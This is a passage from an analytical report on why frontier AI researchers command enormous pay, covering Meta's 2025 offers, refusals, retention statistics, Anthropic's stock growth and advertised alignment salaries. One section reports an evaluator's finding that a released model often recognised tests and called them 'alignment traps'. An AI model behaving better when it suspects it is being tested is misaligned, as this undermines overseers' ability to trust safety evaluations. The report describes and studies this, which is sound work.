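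AI research seems to satisfy both of Rosen's conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one improvement can reach all of them at once. More researchers can't easily replace better ones because companies have limited compute for testing ideas. Experiments already take up most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

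Epoch AI illustrates this with a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar chooses experiments well enough to get a useful insight from three of them, while a very good researcher gets one from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they arrive at the same two insights. If the third insight is worth $100 million, the company should be willing to pay about that much extra for the superstar, whose choices are only one and a half times as productive.

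This example's weak point is its assumption that all the very good researchers would find the same two insights. If their ideas differed, a company could pool their suggestions and run the most promising ten. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers vary and can coordinate to some degree, and that superstars become less valuable when a company has several. In a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, the value of adding another researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. Someone estimating the cost of 50 stars therefore can't assume that companies would pay as much for the fiftieth as for the first.

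Alignment research could satisfy both conditions too. A training method that made models reliably honest could spread to every major model, and a hundred mediocre ideas might not replace it. But a nonprofit that discovered the method would earn nothing from its use, so it has no $10 billion payoff to justify a $100 million salary. The superstar effect makes an alignment researcher expensive only if a company that could earn that much wants to hire the same person.

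### Races between companies

The prize may be even larger if the first company to reach some goal takes most of the profit. Epoch AI suggests that automating much of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If the prize were $10 trillion, a researcher who raised a company's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million.

Companies in a race also have a reason to keep researchers away from their rivals. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that buyers base their bids on what they would lose if a rival got the person. Suppose a researcher would add $60 million to Meta's profits if hired, but would cost Meta $40 million by joining OpenAI instead. Meta should then be willing to pay up to $100 million, although only $60 million of that is for the researcher's work.

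How much of the actual pay this explains depends on whether AI will have only one winner. Goldfarb, the Toronto economist, called this unclear in a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, because in business, unlike sport, many competitors can succeed. He also said that a person who raised Meta's profits by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. At Meta's 2024 profit, an increase of about 0.16 percent for one year would cover that pay. Goldfarb concluded that nobody yet knows whether such people are overpaid or underpaid.

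Little of this part of the price applies to alignment research. A safety funder has no reason to keep a good alignment researcher away from another nonprofit, or from a company where the person would do equally useful alignment work. The race raises a funder's costs only when the candidate could also help a company win it.

### Knowledge of rivals' methods

Researchers remember the results of expensive experiments. Chinese engineers call this knowledge a "recipe", according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A recipe covers the size of the model, the mixture of training data, the order of training stages and many small tricks that a company never publishes. A single full experiment on a large model can cost 100 million yuan (about $14 million) or more. A researcher who helped a company avoid seven failed experiments at that price would save it roughly $100 million, and could do so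 without special talent if they had seen another company make the same mistakes.

Few people have such knowledge, because few companies have enough computing power to produce it. One headhunter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. Recruiters benefit from such claims, but an HR employee at ByteDance also described a list of a few hundred names.

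The extra pay for knowing a company's methods should fall as those methods spread. 华尔街见闻 compares this to a restaurant whose best chef leaves: other restaurants soon learn the dish, and the original loses its advantage. Candidates sometimes reveal their employers' methods in job interviews, before they are hired. A researcher whose pay reflects last year's secrets may therefore command much less in two years. 宁 similarly argues that the extra pay is for filling a position that is an urgent bottleneck, so a person's pay will fall when the bottleneck moves elsewhere, even if the person is just as good as before.

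A nonprofit, especially one that publishes its work, has little use for one company's secret method of beating another. It may still need someone who knows how companies train large models, and that person's outside option includes whatever rivals would pay for the secrets. To hire that person for their experience, the nonprofit would also have to pay for secrets it can't use.

### Leadership and reputation

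Some of the highest-paid researchers are managers. Noam Brown, whom Epoch AI uses as an example of a star, has described himself as a manager at OpenAI. Suppose a leader made a team of 100 people 10 percent more productive. If each team member costs as much as the average Anthropic employee, about $1.3 million a year, the improvement is worth at least $13 million a year. Good management could justify a very large salary for someone whose own research was ordinary.

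Famous researchers also attract other recruits. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, told The Washington Post that hiring a big name works like signing a star quarterback, though she warned against collecting "a trophy case of researchers". If companies pay for this effect, ability may explain even less of the price than Rosen's model implies. Rosen believed that superstars are more talented than their rivals, but by less than their success suggests. The economist Moshe Adler disagrees. His *Stardom and Talent* (2005) describes his theory that stars can emerge among equally talented artists because people like to follow the artists everyone else follows.

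This part of the price does carry over to alignment research, but on a smaller scale. Alignment teams need leaders, and a well-known scientist could draw others into the field. A leader who made ten people 10 percent more productive would add the equivalent of one extra person, which is worth far less than the ten added in the larger team.

The scale could grow if researchers increasingly direct AI agents. Garicano (2025) argues in *AI and the Future of Talent* that AI can turn a small advantage in expert judgment into an enormous amount of value, and Epoch AI expects experienced research managers to benefit most. An alignment researcher with good judgment could then accomplish much more for the same salary, but would also be more attractive to companies.

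### Overbidding

Companies may also pay too much. When several bidders compete for something whose value none of them knows, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse.

Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to any of five companies, which estimate the value at $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $65 million and $80 million. Their estimates are right on average, but if each company bids up to its own estimate, the price will rise until the second-highest bidder drops out at about $65 million, and the winner will lose $15 million. A careful company would bid less than its estimate to allow for this. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI companies misjudge how much researcher quality matters, which would make overbidding more likely.

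In an extension of their model, Gabaix and Landier found that when a small fraction of firms overpay, the pay of all chief executives can rise substantially, because every firm has to compete with the inflated offers. OpenAI's retention bonuses after Meta's campaign fit this pattern, but they are also consistent with Meta having valued its recruits correctly.

Expensive hiring doesn't necessarily produce a larger research staff. Meta hired 778 research scientists in the twelve months to August 2026 and lost 785, according to figures from the firm People in AI that 宁 cites. The count relies on LinkedIn profiles and doesn't measure whether the people who joined were worth more than those who left.

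Overbidding raises the cost of recruiting alignment researchers for as long as it lasts, because an inflated salary is worth as much to a researcher as a justified one of the same size. It may not last long. 宁 argues that high pay depends on employers' cash flow, and that this cash flow is under strain. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. A funder that signed ten-year contracts at current salaries could end up paying far above the market rate.

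### Ability and know-how

If companies are paying chiefly for experience of training frontier models, equally able people without that experience should cost much less to hire. This is the main reason to reject the third step in the argument from Meta's offers, which is that alignment researchers of the same calibre as Meta's recruits must cost about as much.

Suppose a leading mathematician earns $300,000 as a professor and has never trained a large model. If no company would pay more than that, and the mathematician finds alignment as interesting as pure mathematics, a nonprofit could hire them for about $300,000. A researcher of equal ability at a frontier company might have an outside option worth $25 million.

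Chinese pay gives a rough idea of what ability is worth before a person has much frontier experience. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance in 2026 told 华尔街见闻 that his package was 6 million yuan a year, or about $830,000, including stock. The few people at the top of the Chinese market get more than 100 million yuan, over sixteen times as much. Some of the difference must reflect proven achievement and leadership, and the best graduates often have some experience from internships. Still, companies pay these graduates a small fraction of what the top people get, even though they selected them for exceptional promise.

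Matt Deitke was 24 when he joined Meta for about $250 million, too young to have had many years of experience at frontier companies. His package is evidence against the view that such high pay is for know-how gained at those companies, although people who work in the right places may learn it quickly. Meta may have been paying mostly for ability or promise.

Mathematicians can also earn high pay in finance, where firms such as Citadel and Jane Street offer quantitative researchers packages that Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* compares to those of sports stars. Most mathematicians who wanted to work in finance could have done so already, so those who are still university professors have probably shown some reluctance to trade research for money.

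AI companies now want mathematicians too, which is a more recent problem for funders. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes senior academics leaving for frontier companies as AI systems prove results that would once have made a career. The author, a mathematician, adds that many have barely considered whether AI might threaten human survival. If companies keep recruiting from mathematics departments, the best mathematicians will have better outside options, and the discount that funders might hope for will shrink.

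The other difficulty is that some alignment research requires frontier know-how. A researcher who wants to find out why a model misbehaves after post-training needs to understand post-training, and may need access to models that a company hasn't released. A nonprofit can't supply that access by raising salaries. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he considers a machine learning laboratory the best place to do that work.

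Tsimerman's case supports both sides. He reached the top of mathematics and had no career in training frontier models, so his hiring suggests that at least one company values mathematical ability in safety work. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he plans to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI. But he chose an employer that builds frontier models over one that only studies them.

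People disagree about how many alignment problems suit people like him. In the early 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, presented alignment as more of a mathematical problem than a programming one. It later gave up hope of completing its research programme in time. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* says that many of the remaining problems are too vague or too hard. One such problem is to describe how an AI should reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. There is no agreement on what a correct answer would look like, so a mathematician would have to work on that philosophical question before there was anything to prove.

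Other commenters are more hopeful. One has published more than 100 pages of open problems for mathematicians, organised into eight research agendas. Claude and GPT generated them while the commenter was writing a survey paper. But tsvibt, another commenter, thinks it is almost impossible to point newcomers towards the parts of the problem that matter. If tsvibt is right, it would be hard to find useful work for mathematicians, even though they would be cheap to hire.

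The third step therefore doesn't hold in general. It is most plausible for research that only people with recent frontier experience can do, and least plausible for theoretical work. A funder can estimate what a position will probably cost to fill by asking what its best candidates could earn at an AI company. That amount may be very different for two people of the same ability.

### What scientists give up for work they value

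The lowest acceptable pay depends on both the outside option and the mission discount. The mission discount is what economists call a compensating differential. Employers usually have to pay more for dangerous or unpleasant work and can pay less for work that people enjoy.

Such discounts are hard to see in ordinary wage data, because the best workers often get both higher pay and better conditions. Suppose one company offers Ann $100,000 for a job in which she can't publish her research, and another offers her $75,000 for a job in which she can. Ben, a stronger scientist, is offered $160,000 and $120,000 for the same two kinds of job. Each would have to give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. But if Ann takes the first kind of job and Ben the second, someone who sees only their salaries will find that the job with publishing pays $20,000 more.

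The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004) by comparing the salaries that different employers offered the same postdoctoral biologist. This removed differences in ability as employers perceived it. Offers from organisations that let researchers pursue and publish their own science paid about a quarter less. The relationship held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

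The study also identifies an opposing effect. A company that lets its scientists publish may learn about useful discoveries earlier, which makes the scientists more valuable and can raise their pay. Alignment research could have a similar effect on pay at a frontier company, because the company profits from models that do what customers ask, but a nonprofit gets no such commercial benefit.

Stern's estimate should make funders cautious about relying on idealism alone. If a researcher who could earn $25 million elsewhere would give up a quarter of it to work on alignment, a nonprofit would still have to pay $18.75 million. With the same discount, it would have to pay $300,000 to someone who could earn $400,000 elsewhere. But the biologists in Stern's study gave up money for scientific freedom rather than to prevent a disaster. They were also choosing between ordinary salaries, and people may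 give up a much larger share of a fortune than of a middle-class income.

An average discount can also mislead an employer that needs only a few people. If one researcher in twenty would accept almost any pay cut to work on alignment, a small nonprofit could hire only from that group. Some researchers turned down Meta's offers, which suggests that such people exist. As the field grows, employers would have to recruit people with weaker preferences for alignment work and pay them more.

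### Private and social value

Anything Meta might gain from a researcher is private value, a benefit to the employer. Social value counts the gains and losses to everyone. If a researcher's move brings Meta $100 million in profit that OpenAI would otherwise have earned, the move is worth $100 million to Meta and may be worth nothing to society. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second faster than their rivals, with almost no benefit to anyone else.

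High private pay can reduce the social value of a scientist's work. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents. Everyone can use published research, including people who want to check whether AI systems are safe, while patents help companies keep the profits from new ideas. The researchers may still have created more value in total, since neither papers nor patents measure the benefits of better products.

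The researchers who leave academia for industry are often among the most promising. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The essay warns that universities are losing people who could criticize the industry independently.

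Most of the benefits of alignment research would go to people who never pay for it. Suppose a researcher's work reduced the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a million. The expected benefit to society would be $100 million. A company that bore only 1 percent of the loss would value the work at $1 million, and might pay the same person far more to improve its products. The low pay of an alignment researcher would then be a poor measure of the research's value to society.

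A safety funder should therefore treat what Meta pays as a possible cost of hiring a researcher and estimate the benefit separately. It could be sensible to pay $100 million for someone who would create $1 billion of social value if the funder had no better use for the money. But matching Meta's pay just because Meta offered it would make sense only if the qualities that earn Meta money were also the ones needed for alignment research.

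A funder might also count the work that a recruit stops doing. If building more powerful models makes the world less safe, hiring someone away from that work helps even before they contribute to alignment. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, written by a mathematician, suggests that it would be much easier to persuade academics not to join frontier companies than to turn them into alignment researchers. The mathematician reports having convinced about 20 acquaintances to take the danger seriously. Those conversations required no salary, but they relied on personal trust that the mathematician doubts would extend to strangers.

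## How researchers responded to the offers

Meta's offers were an unplanned test of how strongly pay influences where AI researchers work. Someone who turns down $100 million to stay in a job seems willing to accept much less pay to work on a mission they believe in. If many researchers are like that, alignment employers could hire them for far less than Meta offered.

The episode is a seriously flawed test of how researchers respond to large offers, because Meta chose whom to approach, kept its terms private and had no reason to advertise refusals. Those who refused have said little about why. MacLellan (2025) contacted several of them for the Fortune article *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, and none agreed to talk. Most accounts of their motives therefore come from executives, unnamed acquaintances and outside experts.

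### Acceptances and refusals

The best count for OpenAI comes from an August 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which Siegler quotes at length in *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*. Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. The ratio of about one in ten is not a reliable acceptance rate, because both numbers are minimums and some of the people contacted may not have received offers. If Meta made firm offers to only 30 people and hired 10, for example, a third accepted.

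The recruits included Shengjia Zhao, who had spent three years at OpenAI. In July, Zuckerberg picked him to lead the new superintelligence team. Zhao's move is hard to reconcile with Altman's assurance in June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, unless Altman meant only the offers made by then.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that other OpenAI researchers stayed for three reasons. The researchers thought OpenAI was closest to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), they preferred a smaller company, and they did not want their research to serve a product built around advertising. Some evidently gave up money for these reasons. But none of the three is a preference for alignment research, and the first is a reason to keep building more powerful models.

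Meta at first had less success recruiting from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. After Murati declined to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. None had left by the time the Journal published its report.

For Anthropic, the main evidence is the word of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that he had talked to "plenty of people" who turned down offers, and that some would not even speak to Zuckerberg (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). He added that Meta had recruited far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies.

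Zuckerberg's June 30 memo fits that claim, since it listed seven recruits from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. But OpenAI was much larger, with roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, so it lost about 1.75 per thousand to that first group. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and was growing, so it lost at most about one per thousand. If one more Anthropic researcher had accepted, the two rates would have been about the same.

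### Amodei's decision not to match

While OpenAI paid retention bonuses, Anthropic declined to make individual counteroffers. Amodei said the company assigns each candidate a level and does not negotiate it. He argued that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board" and hits someone's name, that person does not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague.

The policy was also much cheaper than matching offers. If 20 researchers share a level at $1 million a year and Meta offers one of them $25 million, matching the offer for that person alone would cost an extra $24 million a year. Matching it for all 20, as equal treatment would require, would cost an extra $480 million a year. Few researchers could be worth that much to keep. A nonprofit that hired one star at Meta's prices would face the same difficulty with the rest of its staff.

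Amodei also thought Meta's method would attract the wrong people. He said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a company's mission, and asked whether it was getting the most enthusiastic researchers or just those most willing to move for money. He had an interest in saying so, because a company that won't match offers needs its staff to believe that loyalty is worth more. But the concern is reasonable for alignment employers, since very high pay would enlarge their applicant pool and could make it harder to identify the people who care about the problem.

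### What the retention figures measure

Journalists often cited SignalFire (2025), an annual report on technology hiring, as evidence that Anthropic's staff were loyal. In the report's sample, 80 percent of Anthropic employees were still at the company after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

These figures can't show how anyone responded to Meta's offers. SignalFire published them on May 20, 2025, before the campaign became public, and they cover people who had joined at least two years earlier. The Anthropic group was hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire (2026) gave no newer retention figures for individual laboratories.

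The method has other limits. SignalFire took the data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. It counted all employees, including those outside research. Meta's AI laboratory has no separate LinkedIn page, so the 64 percent describes all of Meta. DeepMind's 78 percent is almost as high as Anthropic's figure, but DeepMind's paid non-compete agreements may have discouraged some researchers from leaving.

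SignalFire, a venture capital firm, invests in AI companies and uses the same database to help them recruit. Two months after the report, it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), co-written with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. The article credits Anthropic's retention mainly to the company's mission. That is plausible, but the retention data don't test it, and a recruiter for Anthropic has an incentive to favour it.

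A later count by the British firm Zeki Data is more relevant to funders. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied departures per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
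|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The third column assumes that employees leave at the same rate in both years. The last column depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two companies each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year, one that hires 100 will score 10 and one that hires 20 will score 2, although their staff are equally loyal. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, which must account for much of its lead.

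Counts of how many people Meta hired and lost also differ. In August 2025 SignalFire found that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left, which Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) described as the best ratio among the large technology companies. People in AI counted research scientists over the year to August 2026 and found that Meta lost slightly more than it hired. These counts cover different jobs and periods, so they don't establish that retention at Meta collapsed, but they give no sign that its spending made researchers unusually likely to stay.

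Money does seem to have persuaded some people to leave DeepMind. In Zeki's data, 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who left in the twelve months to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Current and former employees told Nolan that the reasons included cash-heavy offers from companies such as Meta, stock in companies that had yet to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, and one former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were now building products for Google.

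### Andrew Tulloch and Thinking Machines

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, became the best-known researcher to turn down one of these offers. In 2025 he rejected a Meta package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the reporting "inaccurate and ridiculous" but did not say what it had offered.

Tulloch had made the opposite choice before. He worked at Meta for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023. According to Siegler, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had tried to hire him almost a decade ago, but by Brockman's account, Tulloch stayed at Facebook (now Meta) because of the money.

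In October 2025 he went back to Meta. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) gives his package as a reported $1.5 billion, but that figure seems to come from the offer he had refused. The terms he accepted are undisclosed and may have been worth less.

Tulloch told colleagues on September 9, 2026 that he was leaving Meta after about eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source, who said he had delayed his departure until Meta launched a new family of models and an assistant called Muse. His reasons for leaving are unclear. If he had accepted the six-year package and it had vested evenly, he would have earned about 15 percent of it by then.

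His colleagues at Thinking Machines soon began leaving too. By April 2026, five of the founding team had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone counting acceptances of Meta's offers in August 2025 would have found none. A refusal may mean only that the person wants to wait, or that the start-up still looks promising.

The later moves don't follow a simple pattern. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder, also returned to OpenAI and then left for Google. A third, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She then reportedly rejoined OpenAI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

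Thinking Machines was apparently becoming more valuable while these people left. Investors valued it at $12 billion in July 2025, and by November it was reportedly discussing a new investment at a $50 billion valuation. The prospect of a fourfold gain did not keep the team together, though some of the founders may have doubted that the higher valuation would last, and they could presumably keep any stock that had already vested.

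### What Meta's spending produced

Meta released the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called it competitive but not dominant. It scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent. It beat all three on a difficult health benchmark, with 42.8 percent. Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and at long autonomous tasks.

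This was a large improvement on Llama 4, whose poor reception had prompted the hiring. Meta said it had rebuilt its methods over nine months and could now reach Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. If so, the recruits may have been worth a great deal to Meta, since it planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital investment in 2026. But the company also bought more compute, acquired a large stake in Scale AI and reorganised its research several times, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the highly paid researchers.

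Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model it had observed. Muse Spark often described test scenarios as "alignment traps". A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which makes the results less informative. Meta found early evidence that this affected a small share of its alignment tests and decided that it was no reason to delay the release. Even after hiring a team that could build a competitive model, Meta still needed people who could work out whether to trust it.

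Meta also had trouble keeping people. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. In August 2025, after a summer of record offers, Meta froze hiring in its AI division, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from its long-standing research laboratory and its AI infrastructure teams. LeCun left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He later warned that many of the people still at Meta would leave.

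### Staying as a financial bet

The refusals at Anthropic look less like sacrifices when the company's stock is taken into account. Anthropic raised money in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, the latest public figure when Meta began making offers. Weeks after the refusals, Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion. The valuation had risen to $965 billion by May 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and to about $1.5 trillion when the company went public that November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

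| Date | Valuation | Multiple of the March 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 1 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 3 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 16 |
| November 2026, at the offering price | $1.5 trillion | 24 |

The price rose further on the first day of trading, and the company ended the day valued at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

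The value of each old share grew by less than the company's value, because Anthropic issued new shares to investors and employees. If the new shares made up 30 percent of the company by the time it went public, each old share rose about 17-fold (24.4 × 0.7 ≈ 17).

Only the unvested part of a researcher's stock affects the decision to leave for Meta, because they would profit from the rise in their vested stock either way. For example, a researcher in July 2025 might have $10 million of unvested Anthropic stock and cash pay of $500,000 a year, and Meta might offer $100 million over four years, including compensation for the forfeited stock. If Meta's share price stays the same and Anthropic grants no further stock, the cost of refusing depends on how the researcher expects Anthropic's share price to change.

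| Expected change in Anthropic's share price | Four-year value of staying | Pay given up by refusing Meta |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $12 million | $88 million |
| Rises fivefold | $52 million | $48 million |
| Rises tenfold | $102 million | None (staying pays $2 million more) |
| Rises 17-fold, as in the estimate above | $172 million | None (staying pays $72 million more) |

The same refusal could therefore reflect a mission discount of up to $88 million or none at all. Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto economist who talked to researchers involved in the bidding, told MacLellan that many were betting their stock in a smaller company would end up worth more than the offer. Others told him they cared more about the company's mission and thought their work could shape the future of civilisation.

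But the financial explanation doesn't cover everyone. The $10 million holding is an assumption, and many employees had less. The average employee's awards were worth $43.9 million at the offering price, or about $2.6 million at the March 2025 share price. Someone with $2.6 million of unvested stock who correctly foresaw a 17-fold rise would still have given up about $54 million by refusing. Meta presumably wanted people with larger holdings than average, but the $2.6 million also includes vested stock, which employees could have kept if they left.

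Nobody in July 2025 could have been sure of a 17-fold rise either. Anthropic was a private company whose shares might have become worthless, while Meta's vested stock was easy to sell. A cautious researcher with the same expectations would have put a higher value on Meta's offer than the table shows. Those who refused therefore were unusually optimistic about Anthropic, were unusually willing to take risks, or valued something other than money.

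Some researchers who turned Meta down may already have been rich enough not to care about the money. To a person with $20 million, another $80 million may make little difference, so refusing it doesn't require much devotion to a mission. A refusal also reflects what the researcher thinks of Meta. Someone who dislikes its products might turn down $100 million from Meta and accept $50 million from Google.

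### Money and mission at Anthropic in 2026

By 2026 Amodei had reportedly expressed concern about new people joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. Axios attributed this to a single unnamed source, but the concern follows from his argument about Meta. Employees who joined in 2021 could hardly have counted on a trillion-dollar valuation, while anyone who applied in the summer of 2026 knew that the company was about to go public.

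Anthropic tried to screen for motive. Its interviewers reportedly asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes an anonymous post on the workplace site Blind in which one candidate said they had answered honestly that this would not make them happy. Interviewers can't learn much from the question when everyone can guess the desired answer, and some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on coaching to get through the interviews.

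Axios also found that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. A researcher who expects this would think they have only a few years to earn a fortune, and would ask for more money to spend one of those years at a nonprofit. Pay might fall later, but a funder who waited could miss the period when alignment research matters most.

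One departure came closer to showing a real financial sacrifice. 凤凰网科技 reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned on September 8, 2026, because they feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control. Anthropic went public ten weeks later. If the researcher held much unvested stock, leaving then was very expensive.

### The choice that nobody faced

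The people who refused Meta's offers stayed at companies that paid very well by ordinary standards and gave them a share in future profits. Nobody known to have received an offer was choosing between a frontier company and a nonprofit with no stock to give. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at the University of California, Berkeley, told MacLellan that culture will never make up for weaker pay, though people think harder about whether they fit a company once the pay is competitive. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, similarly thinks a company's pay has to be in the same "zip code" as its competitors', though money isn't the most important thing in attracting talent.

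Even well-known moves over safety have been between companies. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised his old employer for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His decision suggests an employer's attitude to safety can matter a great deal to an alignment researcher. It doesn't show how much pay he would have given up for safety, because Anthropic could offer him both a safety mission and valuable stock.

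A researcher's refusal to leave Anthropic could even mean that a nonprofit would have to pay them more than Anthropic does. For example, a researcher who earns $2 million a year there might turn down $25 million a year from Meta because they consider Anthropic the best place in the world to work on alignment, with its large models, compute and colleagues. A nonprofit would then have to offer more than $2 million, because the researcher would be giving up the work they prefer as well as their salary. The refusal therefore doesn't show that they would join a nonprofit for $300,000.

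As Anthropic's employees become free to sell their shares, many will have enough money to work wherever they like. Safety funders may soon learn more from how many of them then choose nonprofits, and at what salaries, than from researchers' refusals to join Meta.

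## What alignment researchers are paid

Employers usually advertise salary ranges for alignment researchers, so ordinary pay in the field is much easier to observe than Meta's private offers. The highest ranges from well-known employers reach $850,000 a year. A $100 million package spread over four years would pay $25 million a year, about 29 times as much.

An advertised range is still imperfect evidence of pay, because an employer may exceed it for someone it badly wants. Companies also leave stock out of their ranges, although it makes up a large part of what their staff receive.

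### Salaries at frontier companies

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a fairly typical job. One sample project is to train language models to get round the company's safety techniques and see how well they succeed. Applicants need substantial engineering experience but no doctorate. Anthropic will pay more for some safety work, and the range in its *Research Engineer Frontier Red Team Autonomy* listing goes up to $850,000.

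OpenAI advertised at least two comparable jobs in the spring of 2026. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) is for someone who will develop ways to monitor and correct AI agents, and *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) has the same maximum salary but a higher minimum. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* pays less than a job Google (2026) advertised for someone to build safety into the training of its Gemini models.

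| Employer and role | Advertised salary | Stock | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | $350,000–$500,000 | Extra | 2026 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | $320,000–$850,000 | Extra | Undated |
| OpenAI, Alignment Oversight | $250,000–$445,000 | Extra | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | $295,000–$445,000 | Extra | April 2026 |
| Google, safety training for Gemini | $262,000–$365,000, plus a 25% target bonus | Extra | June 2026 |
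| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | $174,000–$253,000, plus a 15% target bonus | Extra | Undated |

Companies don't seem to pay less for safety work than for other research. OpenAI's *Research Scientist*, an ad for a general research job, also lists $250,000 to $445,000. Google DeepMind's *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* lists $147,000 to $211,000, which is less than the safety engineer's range, though the jobs may differ in seniority. Companies could still give larger stock grants to people who work on products. But these salaries give some support to a modest version of the third step in the argument from Meta's offers, that an ordinary alignment researcher costs a company about as much as an ordinary researcher of another kind.

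Salaries for alignment work have also risen since Meta began its campaign. An earlier version of Anthropic's job ad *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed a range of $315,000 to $340,000. That version mentions the safety report on Claude 4, a model released in May 2025, so it dates from then or later. By June 30, 2026, when a job board posted Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), the minimum had risen 11 percent to $350,000, and the maximum had risen 47 percent. Competition for researchers may explain the increase, but Anthropic may also have widened the range to cover more senior people.

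### Salaries at nonprofits, government institutes and universities

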